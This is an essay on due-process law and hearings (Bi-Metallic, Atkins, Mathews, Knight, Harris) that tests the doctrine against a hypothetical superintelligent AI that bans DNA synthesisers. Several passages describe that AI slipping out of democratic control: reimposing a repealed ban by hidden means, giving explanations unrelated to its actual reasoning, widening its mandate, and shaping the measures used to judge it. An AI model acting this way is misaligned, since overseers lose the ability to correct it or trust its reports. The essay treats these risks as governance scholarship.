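Officials need facts about individuals even to apply a general change uniformly. When calculating food stamps, federal food aid for poor households, they used to ignore 20 percent of a household's earnings. Congress reduced this to 18 percent in 1981, so officials would count $410 of a family's $500 monthly earnings instead of $400. The government said a family of four that still qualified would lose no more than $6 a month, but some families near the eligibility limit lost their benefits entirely.

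Massachusetts notified 16,640 households with earnings by form letter that their benefits would be either reduced or terminated, without specifying which. Recipients sued, arguing that due process entitled them to know what the change meant for their own households. Samuel Alito, then a government lawyer, told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that the states had not needed to gather new information or make new factual determinations about any recipient.

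In *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the letter by seven votes to two. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress may lower a benefit for everyone and that the legislative process gives recipients all the process they are due. They had no greater right to advance notice of the change than other voters had. He set aside errors in individual calculations, noting that every member of the class who contacted the department had kept the old benefit until after a hearing. He added that the case would have been different if the state had based the reductions on findings about individuals and denied them notice and a hearing.

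Brennan answered in dissent that the recipients were objecting to how Massachusetts had carried out Congress's change, using records that its officials knew were out of date, and not to the change itself. More than 9,000 of the households were in a computer system in which staff had left over two-thirds of the scheduled entries unprocessed. In one sample, 585 households had received the letter although the records listed them as having no earnings. The change should not have affected them, but 211 of them, or 36 percent, had their benefits altered. Officials testified that it might have taken a few hours of programming to put each household's own figures in its letter. Without those figures, a family could not tell whether the state had made a mistake in its case, and nobody else could catch the mistake in time.

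Brennan had the better argument. Congress could choose eighteen percent without evidence from any household, but the state needed an earnings figure for each of the 16,640 households to apply it. Those figures are adjudicative facts even if the state collected them long before. Stevens conceded that individual letters may well have been feasible, but he did not think this settled whether the state had broken the regulations. An AI that recalculates something for a whole population is in Massachusetts's position, because every error already in its records carries over into the new result.

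### The price of a hearing

Better procedure costs money. Under the balancing test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh that cost against what the person stands to lose and how many mistakes the extra procedure would prevent. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The trial court thought he should have had one because, in the Supreme Court's summary of its reasoning, disability decisions may involve subjective judgments on conflicting evidence. The Supreme Court disagreed. The reference entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* notes that a person who won at the later hearing received full back payment. Back payment means each mistake does less harm, though it doesn't reduce the number of mistakes, because the person loses only the use of the money for some months.

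Judges do not put numbers into this test, but doing so makes its logic easier to see. Let *p* be the share of people whom officials wrongly deprive of something without a hearing, *q* the share with one, *L* the loss from each mistake and *C* the cost of a hearing. A hearing is then worth holding if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that hearings reduce mistakes from 5 percent to 2 percent and that each mistake costs the person $10,000. A hearing is worth 0.03 × $10,000, or $300 a person. That justifies an automated hearing that costs $5, but not a human hearing that costs $1,500.

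The number of people does not appear in the formula. Hearings for a million people would prevent $300 million in losses and cost either $1.5 billion or $5 million, so the comparison has the same result as it does for one person. This is a problem for Holmes, who emphasized how many people a rule affects. Zoldan also doubts that large numbers are as unmanageable as Holmes supposed. Courts now handle class actions with millions of members, and by one estimate he cites, federal agency judges preside over more than 750,000 proceedings a year.

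The number of people does matter if officials can hold only so many hearings at a time and everyone has to wait. Suppose an agency can hold 100,000 hearings a year, its rule cannot take effect until all of them are finished, and each year of delay costs the public $50 for every person the rule covers. For 10,000 people, the hearings take about five weeks and the delay costs $5 a person. For a million people, they take ten years and the delay costs $500 a person, which is more than the $300 benefit even if the hearings are free. Holmes wrote that there must be a limit to individual argument "if government is to go on", and his point is much stronger when applied to delay than to expense.

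Holding hearings only on request also changes the calculation. On the same figures, hearings would save three people in every hundred from a mistake, which is worth $30,000. If only ten of the hundred ask for a hearing, including those three, the ten human hearings cost $15,000, half of what they are worth. But this works only if people can tell when they have a good claim. The recipients in Massachusetts often could not, because the letter left out their figures. Brennan also warned that such a letter encourages people to appeal whether or not they have a reason to.

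A hearing can also introduce mistakes, because the biologist might be both guilty and persuasive. Suppose that in one of every million hearings about DNA synthesisers, the AI returned a machine to a dangerous person, and the resulting outbreak cost $1 billion. That adds $1,000 to the expected cost of each hearing, which the $300 benefit no longer covers. These figures are invented, and a better hearing might also expose dangerous people whom the AI had missed. But when a wrong release could be catastrophic, the cost of holding the hearing may matter much less than the risk of a mistake.

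### If the AI knows more than the person does

A superintelligence could hold a million hearings at once for a few dollars each, which would weaken Holmes's reason for refusing them. It would also weaken Davis's reason for granting them. The AI might have the biologist's purchase records, her laboratory's door logs and every paper she has published, and its record of what she did last March might be better than her memory. If it knew everything relevant, she would have nothing to add, either about her own conduct or about the dangers of synthesisers in general. Davis's argument would then not support a hearing for either the laboratory order or the equipment ban, so it would give no reason to treat them differently.

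One reply is that the AI's data may be wrong. Sunayana Rane, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes an example from Idaho in *Position* (2025). The state's health department used a statistical tool to cut the support budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. The tool's makers had discarded more than half of the data on past participants and built it from only 733 data points. The department itself estimated that the tool would give 15 percent of people an inadequate budget. In 2016, a federal court held that the department's notices about the cuts violated due process because people could not work out from them why their budgets had fallen.

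A superintelligence would presumably not build anything so crude, but even it cannot always make up for evidence that nobody recorded. If a colleague borrowed the biologist's password and left no trace, the records will point to the biologist however carefully the AI reads them. A well-designed AI would ask her whenever it was unsure, so she needs a right to be heard mainly for the occasions when it is sure but mistaken.

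Even if those occasions are rare, a cheap hearing could be worthwhile. If the AI wrongs one person in a thousand and hearings correct half of these mistakes, they prevent one mistake for every 2,000 people. If each mistake does $10,000 of harm, that is worth $5 a person, which just covers the cost of the automated hearing. The hearing also takes the biologist's time. If she must spend two days collecting records, that time may be worth far more than $5, although she can decline the hearing.

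People can also use a hearing to agree to an alternative, as well as to report facts that the AI could have looked up. The owner of a synthesiser might prefer to keep it under lock and remote inspection instead of giving it up. The AI may be able to predict that she would agree to inspections, but she still hasn't agreed to them. Similarly, a surgeon must ask a patient who is awake for consent to an operation, even when certain that the patient would give it.

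The need for consent is a reason for the AI to offer people choices where it can, and to ask them what they would choose. It does not show that they are entitled to a hearing when there is no choice to offer, because due process has never required consent. Denver could charge an owner for paving that he did not want, as long as it heard him about the amount.

### Being heard by the system that decides

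Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, criticised the *Mathews* test soon after the Court adopted it because it left little room for anything but accuracy and cost. In his view, procedure also affects people's dignity. An official who decides someone's future without listening to her treats her as a thing to manage, even if he gets the answer right. A patient who learns that a committee has discussed her case for a month without speaking to her may reasonably resent that, whatever she thinks of the treatment it chose.

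It is less clear how much of this value would remain if a hearing could never change the result. Suppose the AI had already predicted and allowed for everything the biologist would say. She could still speak, but she might well see the hearing as a performance for her benefit. People want to be heard largely because they want what they say to count, so the dignity of a hearing seems to depend on some real chance that it will affect the decision. Mashaw's point is strongest where the AI remains open to correction, which is also where a hearing can improve accuracy.

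Dignity is also a stronger reason to give a hearing to the biologist than to the owners under the equipment ban. The AI has accused her of something, and she has a particular interest in answering. The owners may feel ignored, but the AI has not accused them of anything or judged them in their absence.

Hearings can also deter government action, whether or not they make decisions more accurate. Mashaw wrote in 1985, in a passage that Zoldan quotes, that rights to trial-type hearings may let citizens "impose costs on government" and so lead it to change or abandon its plans. A conservation group may want a hearing partly to delay drilling in a wildlife refuge, and an oil company may want one partly to delay the refuge's closure to drilling. A superintelligence that could hold all the hearings in an afternoon would not face this pressure. People could be heard more easily, but they would find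 it harder to obstruct a measure. That is a gain when the measure is good, but when it is bad, people lose a way to slow or stop it that has sometimes worked even when their arguments did not.

The most serious difficulty is that the hearing would not be independent. A neutral decision-maker is central to due process, but the biologist would be appealing to the system that wrote the order against her. If it misread her purchases because of a flaw in how it reasons about viral fragments, it would probably misread her explanation for the same reason, and so would another copy of it. The calculation assumed that hearings reduce mistakes from 5 percent to 2 percent, but a hearing before the same AI might barely reduce them.

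Human reviewers could provide some independence, and cheap automated hearings would leave money to pay them. If a million people had a $5 automated hearing and 10,000 of them went on to a $1,500 human one, the total would be $20 million. However, the reviewers might not be able to judge the AI's reasoning. They could check whether a colleague had the biologist's password, but they could hardly check a prediction that she is planning an attack if it is based on forty lawful purchases, none of them suspicious alone.

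Rane argues that today's more complex AI systems are fundamentally incompatible with due process because even their creators cannot explain why they reach a given decision, which leaves a person without the real reason and so with nothing to contest. This seems too sweeping, since the chemist can prove that an order was not hers without knowing how the formula works. But Rane is right about decisions that rest on prediction. A superintelligence could make the problem worse, because it might give an explanation that satisfied the reviewers but had little to do with how it reached its decision. A hearing protects people from such a system only as far as somebody outside it can test the explanation.

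### A million owners

Under the equipment ban, hearings that take little time and effort would make the most difference to owners who ask for an exemption, such as the one whose machine makes only harmless fragments, or a hospital that needs its machine for urgent diagnostic work. Human officials could refuse to consider these requests because there were too many, but an AI could consider them all. It could follow the agency in *Heckler*, which kept its general rule about jobs but let claimants show that the rule did not describe them. With such a system, the owner of the Denver cottage could have shown what his house was worth in a few minutes.

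The AI might still have good reasons to refuse exceptions. If some laboratories may keep their synthesisers, thieves could steal them, and inspectors who find one can no longer assume that it is illegal. Perhaps only a complete ban would prevent outbreaks. But these are arguments about policy, and the AI would have to defend them as such, because it could not justify refusing exceptions by the burden of hearing each case.

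Other owners would object to the ban itself. Donald Dripps, another law professor whom Zoldan quotes, wrote in 1988 that individual hearings on general rules are "not so much impractical as they are redundant". A million owners would probably have only a few hundred different arguments, and the AI could learn these without giving everyone a separate hearing. It would be foolish to ignore these arguments just because Davis thought people have little to add on general facts. The scientists who use synthesisers may know better than anyone what medicine would lose if they were banned.

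Yet part of the dispute would remain even after the AI had understood every argument. The owners and the AI might agree on how likely an outbreak is and how much research the ban would prevent, and still disagree about whether the added safety is worth the lost research. At a hearing, each owner can tell the AI what they think about that, but the hearing gives them no power over the answer.

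## Political control as the substitute for a hearing

Voters can do more than argue with a tax board, at least in principle, because they can elect people who will overrule it or replace its members. Holmes thought this power made up for the hearing that Denver's taxpayers never had. Leaving aside what he wrote about the burden of hearings, his argument runs as follows:

1. A general rule can do people serious harm, so they need some protection from those who make it.
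2. They have power, "immediate or remote", over those who make it.
3. That power protects them well enough to take the place of a hearing.
4. So the government owes them no hearing.

The second premise is a claim of fact, and the word "remote" makes it easy to satisfy. In the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, Holmes went on to say it was obvious that nobody could complain if the state constitution itself had declared Denver undervalued and raised its valuations by forty percent. The comparison overstates voters' control over the two boards' order, since a state's voters normally approve changes to its constitution, and nobody had voted on the order.

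The plaintiff was also a company, and companies cannot vote. Children, most foreigners, and people who own a house in Denver but live in Kansas cannot vote in Colorado either. A general rule protects them all because it treats them the same as people who can. A politician who wanted to spare Denver's homeowners the forty percent increase had to spare the Bi-Metallic Investment Company too. If the boards had raised only the company's valuation, few voters would have cared, and the company would have needed a hearing. The third premise is therefore more plausible for general measures than for individual ones, as Holmes's argument requires.

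In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely worked out when this kind of protection fails. As Zoldan describes the theory, a group that loses one vote can join with others and win the next, so representatives have to pay some attention to everyone. This breaks down when those in power keep their positions by blocking the ways in which voters could replace them, or when a majority permanently denies a minority the protection that other groups get. Ely thought courts should intervene in both cases.

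Ely was defending the power of judges to strike down statutes, and a hearing is a much weaker remedy. If a majority bans the headscarves that a minority wears, a hearing for each woman would establish only that she wears one. The minority needs someone to review the ban itself. Ely's critics Ryan Doerfler and Samuel Moyn also doubt that courts have historically paid more attention to minorities than legislatures have.

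### Twenty instructors in Minnesota

The U.S. Supreme Court turned Holmes's remarks into a broad rule in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984). Minnesota required public employers to discuss policy with their professional employees, but if the employees had chosen a union, the employer could hold these formal talks only with it. At the state's eighteen community colleges, the talks covered matters such as the curriculum, financial planning and the choice of administrators. The union sent only its own members. Twenty instructors who had not joined it sued in 1974, and a trial court held that the First Amendment's protection of speech and association entitled them to a fair chance to take part.

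The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for five justices, held that the Constitution gives the public no right to be heard by bodies that make policy, and that being affected more than others by a policy gives no one a greater right to be heard. She wrote that people who dislike a policy, or think officials unresponsive, should make this known "principally at the polls".

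Twenty instructors were too few to decide a Minnesota election over the curriculum, but they had other ways to reach the people in charge. They could write to the colleges' governing board or meet its members, and college presidents held lunches and town meetings to collect opinions. O'Connor also gave reasons unrelated to elections. She wrote that government would "likely grind to a halt" if the Constitution dictated whose views officials must hear, and that judges would have no workable way to define or enforce such a right.

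*Knight* is weaker authority against the owners of synthesisers than it looks. O'Connor noted that the instructors had not claimed a deprivation of life, liberty or property. An owner who must hand over her machine plainly loses property. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but rejected the "sweeping assertion" that officials never have to hear interested citizens on policy. In his view, officials' freedom to choose whom they hear depends on the decision and on the institution that makes it. Three justices dissented, including Brennan, who thought that faculty members should not have to join a union to get their views heard (summarised in Vile, 2009, *Minnesota Board for Community Colleges v. Knight (1984)*). Marshall's approach would be the most useful for cases involving an AI, because it would let a court consider whether the institution making the policy answers to anybody.

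### Two readings of Holmes

Whether a court should ask that question depends on whether general measures are exempt because due process does not reach them or because politics already supplies the process due. Zoldan reports that even a leading treatise's two authors disagreed on this. He discusses this in a footnote because it does not affect his analysis of the Denver cases.

If the due process clause does not apply to general measures, it does not cover the equipment ban, just as it does not cover a shop's refusal to serve a customer. An owner could prove that no voter had influenced the AI in twenty years and still lose. A judge who reads the clause this way may believe that political control is the reason for the exemption, but he does not check for it in each case. The exemption applies even when that control is absent, as a speed limit outside a school applies on Sundays unless the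 sign makes an exception.

If politics is the process due, the exemption from a hearing applies only when voters have some influence over the AI. An owner who proves that they have none has shown that the government gave her no process, and she wins.

The Supreme Court has used language that fits each reading. Holmes wrote that people's rights "are protected" by their power over the rule-makers, which assumes that they have rights against a general rule. Stevens wrote in *Atkins* that the legislative process had given food stamp recipients all the process they were due. But O'Connor wrote in *Knight* that *Bi-Metallic* had rejected due process as the source of any duty to listen. The Court did not need to choose between the readings, because every rule in these cases came, directly or indirectly, from an elected legislature.

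The reading that treats politics as the process due seems better. The clause protects "any person", and someone who has to give up her synthesiser loses just as much property if a million others lose theirs on the same day. A lawyer who says the clause does not cover her needs to explain why, and the usual explanation is that she can protect herself politically. If that is the reason for the exemption, it is odd to apply it where everyone knows she has no such protection.

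Judges might still be reluctant to measure political power. Holmes wrote that the Court had to assume "the proper state machinery" had been used, and a judge could likewise presume that voters have enough control over any lawful public body. That presumption would be sensible for tax boards, because nobody can say how much influence a Denver homeowner has over one. But people base such presumptions on experience, and nobody has experience of voters controlling a superintelligence.

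### Did Denver's voters have any control?

Even *Bi-Metallic*, the original case, may not fit the theory. Zoldan points out that around 1900 many Americans regarded cities as unhealthy places with corrupt governments, and that Colorado's legislature had passed special laws to take over some of Denver's affairs. The forty percent increase might therefore show that the city could not defend itself against the state's rural interests. He thinks the usual account also underrates the political power of the owners in *Londoner*. They were few, but owners on other streets had reason to support them because they could expect paving bills later. If the taxpayers in both cases had some political power but not much, political power cannot explain why only the *Londoner* owners got a hearing.

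According to the Colorado Supreme Court's opinion in *People ex rel. Colorado Tax Commission v. Pitcher* (1914), a suit to make Denver's assessor apply the increase, the tax commission had found valuations too low in 58 of the state's 63 counties and had ordered increases in all of them. Denver's taxpayers therefore had possible allies across rural Colorado. But Denver's increase was about $102 million of the roughly $187 million statewide, or more than half. These figures do not show whether that was unfair, because Denver may have had the most property or the assessor who undervalued it most.

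The state also set its property tax for that year at 1.3 mills, or $1.30 for every $1,000 of valuation. The order therefore added $2.60 to the state tax on a house whose valuation rose from $5,000 to $7,000. Few people would probably choose a governor because of $2.60, although the increase would have mattered more to a company with a lot of real estate. The state constitution allowed a rate of up to four mills, so Colorado could have doubled the rate, as Holmes supposed.

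Local control may even have caused the problem, because the constitution required each county to elect an assessor every two years, and an assessor could please his voters by keeping valuations low. Denver's taxpayers thus had much more influence over their assessor than over the state boards that overruled him.

Zoldan's evidence is suggestive at best, since general hostility to cities does not prove that rural politicians imposed this particular increase. It does show that Holmes presumed the taxpayers had power over the boards without looking into how they could use it. That presumption was a modest risk in Denver in 1913, because the taxpayers could vote in state elections, they had allies, and most of them stood to lose only a few dollars.

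### A rule-maker nobody can vote out

Suppose the AI charged with preventing epidemics has been in place for years, and voters cannot remove, overrule or understand it. Perhaps hospitals, ports and laboratories depend on it so heavily that switching it off would cause more deaths than it would prevent. Perhaps Congress can repeal the equipment ban, but the AI can achieve the same effect as the ban the next day by other means.

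The AI might not even need a rule that anyone can read. It could raise the cost of the insurance that laboratories must carry, slow down import permits for certain chemicals and direct research grants elsewhere, until hardly anyone could afford to run a synthesiser. Scientists would notice that their machines had become expensive but might blame the manufacturers, and people cannot vote against a policy if they do not know that somebody chose it.

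In these conditions the second premise of Holmes's argument is false, so its conclusion no longer follows. The biologist under the laboratory order still has a right to a hearing, because that right never depended on her vote. The owners under the equipment ban get no hearing, and they have lost the political power that was their only protection. A wider ban leaves more people in this position.

In a working democracy, a rule that hurts more people makes more voters angry, so political protection tends to grow as hearings become harder to arrange. This is a large part of why exempting general measures from hearings has been tolerable. It also discourages officials from making a measure broader than it needs to be, since a mayor who closed every restaurant to get rid of one dirty kitchen would anger many voters. An AI that nobody can vote out would not face this pressure. If hearings were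 at all inconvenient for it, it could avoid them by banning everyone's machine instead of one person's.

Ely's theory only partly covers this situation. An official whom nobody can remove resembles his first kind of breakdown, in which those in power close off the means of replacing them, although the AI may have done so unintentionally. The situation does not much resemble his second kind, in which a majority shuts out a minority, because nobody else controls the AI either. Coalitions would not help the owners, and Ely's remedy of going to court would help only if the AI obeyed judges more readily than it obeyed voters.

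### Central banks and revocable power

Americans already live under many rules made by officials they cannot vote out. A central bank can raise interest rates and put builders out of work, and voters have no direct say in it. If voters' remote power over a central bank is enough to meet Holmes's standard, perhaps their power over an AI is too.

The comparison is partly fair, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes several ways elected officials keep some control over central banks. The bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, and its leaders must testify before the legislature. Legislators, with help from economists on their staff, can see whether the bank has met its inflation target. They can replace its leaders as their terms end, and occasionally they change its mandate. This is slow, and a builder who goes bankrupt this year gains nothing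 from a new mandate in three years. Political control over central banks is therefore already a rather poor substitute for a hearing, although it is more than nothing.

If legislators had as much control over an AI as they have over a central bank, the AI would be no more remote than the bank, and Holmes's argument would apply equally to it. A person who finds central banks too remote would presumably object to both. The key question is whether elected officials can judge the AI's results and change its instructions, and calling it an independent agency does not settle that.

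A second reply is that the legislature gave the AI its power and can take it back. This is a good reply where it is true in practice. But a legal power to revoke can be of little use if the legislature's only choices are to keep the AI or dismiss it. If the AI prevents thousands of deaths a year, no sensible legislature will dismiss it over a ban on one kind of laboratory equipment, however many scientists complain. To protect the equipment's owners, legislators need a way to cancel the ban while keeping the AI, and some assurance that the AI will not bring the ban back in another form.

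The AI's mandate may also grow, and Rost describes three ways this could happen. Legislatures may see that the system does its first job well and give it others. It may exceed its mandate in an emergency and receive approval afterwards because the intervention worked. Or the limits of the mandate may be unclear, so that preventing epidemics could come to include housing, farming and travel. Voters might approve every step and still end up with a system they could not do without.

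Formal checks often depend on political conditions that are not written into the law. In 2012, objections from twelve national parliaments obliged the European Commission to review its proposal on the right to strike and similar action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because member governments did not support it. Rost concludes that the parliaments' check worked only because other political conditions already favoured withdrawal. A legislature's power over an AI might depend on politics in the same way. Legislators may also prefer not to use that power, because they can blame the AI for unpopular rules. Chesterman (2026) raises a similar concern in *From Slaves to Synths?*, warning that people could hide behind AI systems if the law made those systems legal persons.

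The third reply is that Holmes's political argument was not the only reason for the exemption. A million owners would still repeat the same few hundred arguments, and judges would still struggle to say whom a policymaker must hear. These are good reasons not to give every owner a trial about the ban, but they don't justify leaving owners without any protection. The owners could accept all of them and ask for something else, such as a vote in Congress before the ban takes effect.

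### Why several checks could fail at once

Rost examines a case close to that of the AI in charge of preventing epidemics. He imagines a superintelligent system with a limited job under a constitution. Human institutions can override it and must periodically renew its authority. He assumes that it at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds do not depend on a hostile machine. He then applies six tests, drawn mostly from theories about existing institutions.

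| Test | What it asks | Rost's result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the system have a right to govern that people could accept? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone impose consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is open to dispute |
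| Non-domination | Can people contest and control what it does? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Does government keep working if the system fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it persists however people build the system and gets worse as the gap in ability widens. He sees two of the four, subsidiarity and resilience, as hard but familiar problems of institutional design. An independent body could help with subsidiarity by enforcing the limits of the system's mandate. Several AI systems that check one another could help with resilience, since government would no longer depend on a single system.

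Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination are different, because political theorists have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds. Many of them hold that a government must justify its power with reasons citizens can follow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a secret program that predicted whether offenders would commit new crimes, as long as the judges received warnings about its limits. The program was a simple statistical model, and the only reason people could not inspect it was that the company that made it claimed it as a trade secret. A superintelligence might disclose everything and still reason in ways no human could follow. Rost does not think better institutions can solve this, and he says no existing theory explains what would count as a justification in such a case.

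He also argues that checks that now work separately would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. With a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would weaken at once, because all three require people who can evaluate what the system does. If overseers cannot tell a good decision from a bad one, they cannot accept the system's reasons, judge its performance or know when to contest its decisions. He thinks the other three tests go wrong for separate reasons.

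The political power Holmes describes requires less than Rost's theorists do, though it looks like another check of this kind. Voters can look at their tax bills and vote against the people who appointed the tax board without following the board's reasoning. An AI whose reasoning nobody understood could remain under political control if people could see its results and act on them.

The results of the equipment ban would be hard for voters to see. Suppose that the chance of an engineered outbreak each year is 2 percent without the ban and 1 percent with it. The chance of ten years without an outbreak is then about 82 percent without the ban and 90 percent with it, so voters could learn very little from ten such years about whether the ban had worked. They would know the harm it had done, because laboratories would have lost their machines. But they would have to rely on an estimate of the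 benefit, and the best one would probably come from the AI. Rost argues more generally that such a system could also anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it.

### Knowing best and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund, whose work Rost draws on, calls the step from superior knowledge to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know that a patient should stop drinking, but she has no authority to lock up his wine. Likewise, even if the AI knows better than any voter how dangerous synthesisers are, and voters would only make mistakes by overruling it, that knowledge does not give it a right to rule.

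Estlund's point is correct, but it does not show that an AI could never have authority. When officials order a quarantine on doctors' advice, people have to obey because a law gives the officials that power. A legislature could give an AI authority in the same way. The AI's intelligence would be a reason to choose it, but its right to issue orders would come from the people who could choose otherwise. If they can no longer choose otherwise, only the AI's knowledge is left to justify its orders, and Estlund's objection applies in full.

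Some theories of legitimacy give good results more weight. According to Rost, the philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. The owners have reason to prevent epidemics, so the AI might be legitimate even if they cannot understand its reasoning. They would still need some way to tell whether obeying it had served them well, and ten years without an epidemic would not be enough to show this for the equipment ban.

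The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that no one has the capacity to interfere with a person arbitrarily. Unchecked power therefore makes people unfree even if its holder never misuses it. For example, a tenant is not free in this sense if her landlord could evict her at any moment. Even if he is kind and never does, she still has to avoid displeasing him. On this view, an AI that could ban whatever it liked would dominate people before it had banned anything. A government avoids dominating its citizens only if they have what Pettit calls "equally shared control" over it.

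Pettit and Holmes both look for protection in people's power over those who rule them. But Holmes accepted remote power and did not ask whether Denver's taxpayers shared it equally with other Colorado voters. Many existing agencies would fail Pettit's standard, and no American court has made it a requirement of due process. The standard is more useful for explaining what the owners have lost when the AI rules well. They may be safer and no poorer, but they depend entirely on its goodwill.

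### How much depends on the size of the gap

Rost's conclusions rest on his assumption that the gap in ability is "radical", meaning that overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to keep the usual checks working. This makes part of his result true by definition, because checks that depend on evaluating the system fail if people cannot evaluate it. He adds an explanation of which checks these are and why they would fail together. He does not show that a superintelligence would be so far beyond its overseers.

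He also considers a related objection, that a machine no citizen can match was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. Central banks, for example, largely pass the accountability test, while emergency powers do worse on corrigibility. That is a reasonable defence of the tests, but it leaves open how large the gap between the machine and these institutions would be.

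The gap between the AI's reasoning and what people can assess might be smaller than Rost assumes, at least for many decisions. People can often check an answer they could not have found themselves, just as someone who cannot solve a crossword can still see that the solution fits. They could also set one AI to look for faults in another's reasoning, though this would help little if the systems shared the same errors or cooperated with one another. Rost considers a single system and accepts that several with different aims might change his results, particularly on non-domination and resilience. He also accepts that engineers might be able to fix the failure of legitimacy if it comes from a lack of tools for reading the AI's reasoning rather than from a limit of human minds.

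Intelligence is also different from power. Rost treats a system that far exceeds its overseers in intelligence as having, for that reason, an uncontrolled capacity to interfere. But a brilliant prisoner may understand the guards far better than they understand him and still be unable to open the door. If people kept control of the laboratories, the police and the electricity supply, they might be able to stop a system whose reasoning they could not follow. Rost would answer that a sufficiently capable system could find a way around such controls. He may be right, but that is a prediction, which his theory of government does not establish.

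The gap could also differ from one rule to another. Engineers can test whether a DNA synthesiser above a certain limit assembles long pieces of DNA, and scientists can estimate how much research would stop without it. But they might have no way to check the AI's forecast that someone will misuse such a machine within five years. Congress can examine the AI's case for a ban, and overrule the AI with some confidence, if the case rests mainly on tests of the machines. If the case rests mainly on the forecast, Congress would still have the legal power to repeal the ban but might not know whether it should.

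## General rules written to affect known people

Even if Congress can check the AI's case for a rule, it may not be able to tell whom the AI wrote the rule to hurt. The wording of the foreseen ban does not show whether the AI chose its technical limit for safety or to catch the twelve laboratories. Distrust of legislators who write a rule with particular people in mind has a long history in American law, and the reasons for it are much older than the Denver cases.

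### Laws for particular people

A bill of attainder is a statute that punishes particular people without a trial. State legislatures passed many in the years around the Revolution. Zoldan describes bills that named individuals and ordered that their property be confiscated, or that they be banished or even put to death. Legislatures also decided pending lawsuits, cancelled individual debts and excused people from prosecution. A council that reviewed the Vermont legislature's work was appalled that the legislature had made a named person an "exception to the general rule". The federal Constitution prohibits both Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder.

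A legislature that punishes one person decides that she is guilty without hearing her answer. It may also be acting out of dislike for her, which is less likely when a law applies to everybody. The Supreme Court linked this concern to due process in *Hurtado v. California* (1884), when it wrote that law must not be "a special rule for a particular person or a particular case". The Court still rejected Hurtado's argument that California could not try him for murder without a grand jury.

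Legislators can single people out without naming them. Soon after the Civil War, in *Ex parte Garland*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred lawyers from the federal courts unless they swore that they had never supported the Confederacy. The Court called the law a bill of attainder even though it named nobody.

During the nineteenth century, courts also came to distrust laws that singled out groups. They called a law class legislation if it favored or burdened one group at another's expense without a good public reason. In *Connolly v. Union Sewer Pipe* (1902), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on restraining trade because it exempted farmers. If restraining trade harmed the public, it also did so when farmers did it. Judges also asked whether a law came from favoritism or spite, whether its categories matched real differences between people, and whether those who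 paid for a public project got enough in return.

### Did the right to a hearing come from this doctrine?

Zoldan argues that it did, and that the right is a surviving piece of a doctrine that courts have otherwise mostly abandoned. The owners in *Londoner* called their charges "special legislation", a common term for improperly targeted laws, though they admitted that many people had to pay. They complained that the paving district left out land that would also benefit, and that they were paying for an improvement the whole city would enjoy. In *Bi-Metallic*, by contrast, the state had ordered increases in most of its counties, so Denver did not look singled out.

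His best evidence is *Norwood v. Baker* (1898), another case about charging landowners for a road. The Supreme Court held that the charge could not substantially exceed the benefit to the land, and that owners were entitled to a hearing on whether it did. This helps explain why the owners in *Londoner* got a hearing, even though the usual remedy for class legislation was to strike down the law.

The rest of the evidence is circumstantial. Lawyers make many arguments in a brief, and judges can rule for their clients without accepting them all. In *Londoner*, Justice Moody let the city set the paving district's boundary without hearing the owners. If the Court had mainly feared that Denver was singling out an arbitrary group, it should have worried about that boundary at least as much as about the bill for each lot. Holmes is also unlikely to have carried on the doctrine. He dissented in *Londoner*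 and in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), which struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Some historians attribute the *Lochner* decision to hostility to class legislation.

*Norwood* also has a simpler explanation. How much a road benefits a lot is a fact about that lot, so its owner needs a hearing whether or not anyone has singled him out. The need to decide such individual facts is enough to explain the result, though Zoldan may well be right about the ideas judges had in mind.

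The doctrine also covered rules that favored a particular person, a problem that a hearing for that person would not correct. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), an appeals court found that the only purpose of an EPA rule was to "rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". That manufacturer had no complaint, but its competitors sued because the agency had skipped notice and comment, and they won.

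Zoldan does not recommend reviving the whole doctrine. He admits that judges would have to rely on intuition to decide which differences between people are real, as they did in 1908 when they thought it obvious that women needed shorter working hours than men. But he thinks this is less risky when judges are deciding whether to require a hearing, because a court that suspects targeting would only send the matter back for one, without striking down the policy. His theory also directs attention to why officials drew a line where they did, which courts can miss if they look only at how many people are affected or whether others could join the class.

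### A desert lot and other narrow rules

In 1984 Steven Harris bought three quarters of an acre of desert near Palm Springs, California, for $15,000 and started renting out all-terrain vehicles there. Riverside County was preparing a land-use plan for more than a hundred square miles, and its draft kept his commercial zoning. The county published notice of a public hearing on November 1, 1985. Four days later, a developer and a city councilman asked the county to rezone Harris's land and the land around it as residential, partly to get rid of the "motorcycle park". The county did so in December without telling him. Harris found out only after his arrest the following January in a dispute over how he ran the business. He would have to pay a nonrefundable fee of $2,400 to $3,000 just to apply for his old zoning.

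The trial court held that the plan was legislation, so Harris had no right to individual notice. Judge Boochever (1990), in *Steven J. Harris, Plaintiff-appellant, v. County of Riverside, Defendant-appellee*, reversed that decision for the Ninth Circuit appeals court. He considered the change to Harris's lot separately from the plan that contained it. The plan affected a whole valley, but the county had "specifically targeted" Harris's property after publishing its notice, and the change affected almost nobody else. The county should have notified Harris individually, so its rezoning of his land was invalid.

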